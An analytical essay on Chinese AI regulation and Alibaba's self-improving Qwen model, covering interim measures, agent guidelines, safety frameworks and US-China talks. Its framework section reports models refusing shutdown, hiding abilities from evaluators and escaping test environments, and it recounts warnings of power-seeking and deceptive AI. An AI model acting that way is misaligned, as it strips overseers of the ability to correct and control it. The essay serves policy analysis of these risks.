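China has no general AI statute. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write a narrow rule for each new technology or use and rely on existing cybersecurity, data and privacy laws for the rest.

The main rules for a company with a public chatbot are the interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. The company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before it launches a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The measures exempt research that a company has not offered to the public in mainland China. Alibaba could therefore run Qwen3.8-Max's self-improvement loop for a month without filing anything under the measures, as long as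 it kept the results in-house.

Compliance Week, a trade publication, warned that a retrained model can cross a threshold that the original filing did not cover. This would become routine if models keep learning after release, as Wu predicts.

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, with a visible mark for users and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Labels help people spot fake videos, but they don't affect who controls the system that made them. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring. The article sets no safety test for developers.

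Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace compared Alibaba's legal duties with OpenAI's in The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). California requires companies to plan for the possibility that an AI system exceeds human control or causes many deaths, while China's rules focus more on information control and data protection. Part of the contrast between Wu and the American lab leaders may therefore come from the law, since an American lab must plan for loss of control whether or not its chief executive worries about it.

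Two sets of Chinese rules from 2026 are more relevant. Ethics rules reported in April require research on models that can sway public opinion and on highly autonomous decision-making systems to undergo an expert review organised by the authorities, according to CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026). Unlike the filing system, these rules apply to research. But a project that already has regulatory approval in the relevant area can skip the review, and it is unclear whether a model that trains its successor counts as a decision-making system.

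In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave the final decision with the user. Qwen3.8-Max was acting as an agent when it searched logs and designed experiments. On a broad reading, Alibaba's engineers were its users and should have kept the final say over what it did. But the guidelines seem to be aimed at products, so Alibaba could argue that they do not cover its own experiment.

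Chinese courts may add to the pressure on AI companies. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a Supreme People's Court opinion under which the provider of a generative AI service is liable only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe a higher duty of care when a system has greater autonomy. A company that lets a model train itself would then have more to prove after an accident, so it has a reason to keep records of who was supervising.

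Stricter rules are probably on the way. On 29 June the State Council, China's cabinet, called for better AI testing and certification systems, and Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) concluded that Beijing was preparing to "gate model releases". In August a Foreign Ministry official said that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law. As of late 2026, none of the binding rules described here mentions recursive self-improvement or requires a developer to show that it can stop a self-improving system.

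### What the Safety Governance Framework adds

The guidance is much more direct. The first version of TC260's framework, released in September 2024 under the CAC's direction, did not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, added to this scenario a sudden "leap" in intelligence before the search for resources and power, according to The Straits Times. It also made preventing loss of control a governing principle. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

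Wu's 2025 roadmap has a similar leap, the "singularity", but where TC260 warned of a power-seeking machine, he foresaw super scientists.

Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, and several of its warnings closely fit Alibaba's work. TC260 notes that poorly controlled synthetic data can accumulate and amplify errors when developers feed it back into training, and Qwen3.8-Max built its own training examples. The committee also describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment and into outside systems. It warns that other people can remove the safety mechanisms from open-weight models and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models because outsiders can hardly audit them.

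Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is not compulsory but gives regulators a standard for assessing companies. Companies also helped draft it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). As the head of AI at one of China's largest developers, Wu very likely knew that official guidance treats recursive self-improvement, his chosen path, as a possible danger. But the framework also calls innovation the first priority, so he could pursue that path without defying it.

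### AI Plus and China's proposals abroad

China's main industrial policy for AI promotes its use. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" opinions, which aim for an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Matt Sheehan, whom Afra Wang quotes, noted that the document does not cite AGI as the driver of these changes and pays little attention to frontier AI. It focuses on what roughly present-day AI can do for the Communist Party's economic, social and political goals.

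Wu announced his pursuit of ASI a month later. The second stage of his roadmap, the spread of agents, is close to AI Plus, but the third goes well beyond it. The government's emphasis had not changed by July 2026, when Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he praised AI Plus, smart devices and intelligent manufacturing but did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

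Xi asked "How to get along with thinking machines?", nearly the same question Wu had put to his own audience ten months earlier. Wu answered with optimism, while Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and for constant work to "forestall loss of control".

Specialists disagree about how much to read into the speech. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on it, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called it Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She doubted that it showed concern about alignment as safety researchers understand it, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group saw a real if subtle change. She said Chinese officials treated the safety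 of foundation models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and paid more attention as the models neared the frontier. She added that China still imposes only modest requirements on them.

China wants the United Nations to play a larger role in AI governance, and it wants common rules that developing countries help to write. The Foreign Ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supported talks on an international institution to govern AI. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and Xi announced in July 2026 that it had been set up in Shanghai. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described the organisation as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw poorer countries towards Chinese AI.

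Open models are part of that offer, and Xi endorsed open source in the speech. Wu's plan to make Qwen the "Android" of AI therefore has political support in China, even though TC260 has pointed out what a developer loses by publishing a model's parameters.

### What came of the Trump and Xi talks?

Xi and Donald Trump discussed AI in Washington in the days after Wu's speech. They had agreed in May to hold a government dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they set its next round for November and added a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Associated Press judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, in a report carried by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

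The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Later reports are therefore easy to misread, because American officials who speak of a superintelligence dialogue mean AI in general, including systems far less capable than what Wu calls ASI.

Before Trump and Xi met in November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*,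 2026). This is the American account, and neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

None of this yet binds Alibaba. An incident channel lets one government warn the other after something goes wrong, and the military understanding concerns armed forces. Shared testing methods could matter more to Qwen if Beijing adds them to its own release rules.

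### Warnings inside China

Chinese scientists discuss the dangers of superintelligence openly, sometimes in state media. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave an interview to a commentator from the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, and China Daily published excerpts in February 2026. In *Superintelligence development*, Zeng (2026) said that even small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could have catastrophic consequences, because its abilities would amplify those differences. He expected the main current method of teaching models human values, which relies on human feedback, to fail for superintelligence. He said it was "better to slow down a bit" than to rush into something irreversible.

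Zeng also said that superintelligence cannot simply be compared to any technological tool in history. Wu's case for optimism depends on such comparisons, mainly with electricity.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, has collected similar statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI has an interest in showing that China would cooperate, so its quotations need checking. The memo omits words from the middle of Xi's sentence on loss of control. In the full speech, Xi uses those words to call for precise oversight and for AI to develop "for good and for humanity", so the cut does not distort his meaning. But the memo also leaves out his call to seize a "rare, historic opportunity", and its summary, that Xi warned AI could escape human control, is blunter than anything he said.

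Other quotations are stronger. Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that there was a risk of AI causing human extinction, a remark MIRI takes from the Global Times' text of his briefing. He also signed the 2023 extinction statement, as did Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", which MIRI cites from the South China Morning Post. MIRI's April version adds a report in The Economist that in 2024 the party's central committee listed AI risks beside biohazards and natural disasters.

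MIRI quotes officials and scientists but no company executives. Their statements show that the subject is not forbidden, but they are weaker evidence about what a chief executive can safely say, since an executive, unlike a scientist, has a share price to protect and products awaiting approval.

### Why has Wu said so little about the dangers?

Fear of the authorities is the first explanation that comes to mind for what an Alibaba executive says. In 2020 Jack Ma, the company's best-known founder, criticised China's regulatory system shortly before Ant, its financial affiliate, was due to sell shares, and the sale never went ahead. Regulators then targeted other technology companies, and the head of the delivery company Meituan attracted scrutiny for posting a Tang dynasty poem that some people read as criticism of the state. Wang writes that many founders have since kept to technical jargon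 or said nothing.

This fails as a general account of Wu. He forecast machines that surpass humanity when national policy was about applications, which a timid executive would not have done. Wang herself treats the speech as a break with the silence.

A narrower kind of caution is more plausible. Promises of Chinese technological leadership please officials, whereas a warning might suggest that regulators had missed something. That could have made Wu cautious in September 2025, before Xi had spoken publicly about AI and loss of control. A year later, Wu could have repeated Xi's own phrase at little risk. Joining the American call for a slowdown would have been riskier, because the Global Times, a state newspaper, had just attacked it as a "Cold War" tactic. Politics may well explain why Wu did not join that call, but not his silence about Alibaba's own safeguards.

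He may instead regard safety as the government's job. The state sets the rules, and a company that has passed its assessments might see nothing to add. However, TC260's framework gives developers responsibilities, and the agent guidelines call for them to build the means of intervention. Wu also told the Wuzhen conference that AI companies should prevent a digital divide, so he does not leave every social problem to officials. He does not say in the 2025 transcript, or in press accounts of his 2026 speech, that the state will take care of control.

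The commercial explanation has more direct support. *Alibaba says it built the 'most powerful AI chip in China'* (Chan, 2026) reports that Wu presented the Zhenwu V900 at the 2026 conference, calling it the most powerful chip in China, and that the company cited "exponentially" rising demand for computing as it set out its data-centre plans. An executive selling that much equipment has an obvious reason to emphasise what it will do for buyers. Yet Amodei and Altman also have customers and investors, and they talk about catastrophe, so selling AI does not require an executive to stay silent about its risks.

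Wu may believe what he says. He has been consistent for two years, and he raised the question of coexistence himself. There is also a respectable Chinese argument for distrusting how Americans talk about AI risk. Dong (2025), a Tsinghua University researcher, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that countries and companies compete to define AI risk, and that the American stress on existential risk makes Silicon Valley look like an essential partner in controlling it. An executive who agreed could ignore the American warnings in good conscience, though he would have to explain why Chinese regulators now give some of the same warnings.

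We can't tell from the public evidence whether Wu is sincerely optimistic or selling, because either motive would produce the same keynote. Even at Wuzhen, a conference on internet policy, where he was more patient about the arrival of ASI and said more about social harm, he was still promoting Alibaba's "super AI cloud". It is almost as hard to tell deference to the state from a narrow political caution, because either would lead him to leave the subject of control to officials. New rules might make some of these motives easier to distinguish. If Beijing starts to require safety tests before release, a salesman will have a reason to advertise Alibaba's results, and an executive who had been waiting for the state to lead will have something to follow.
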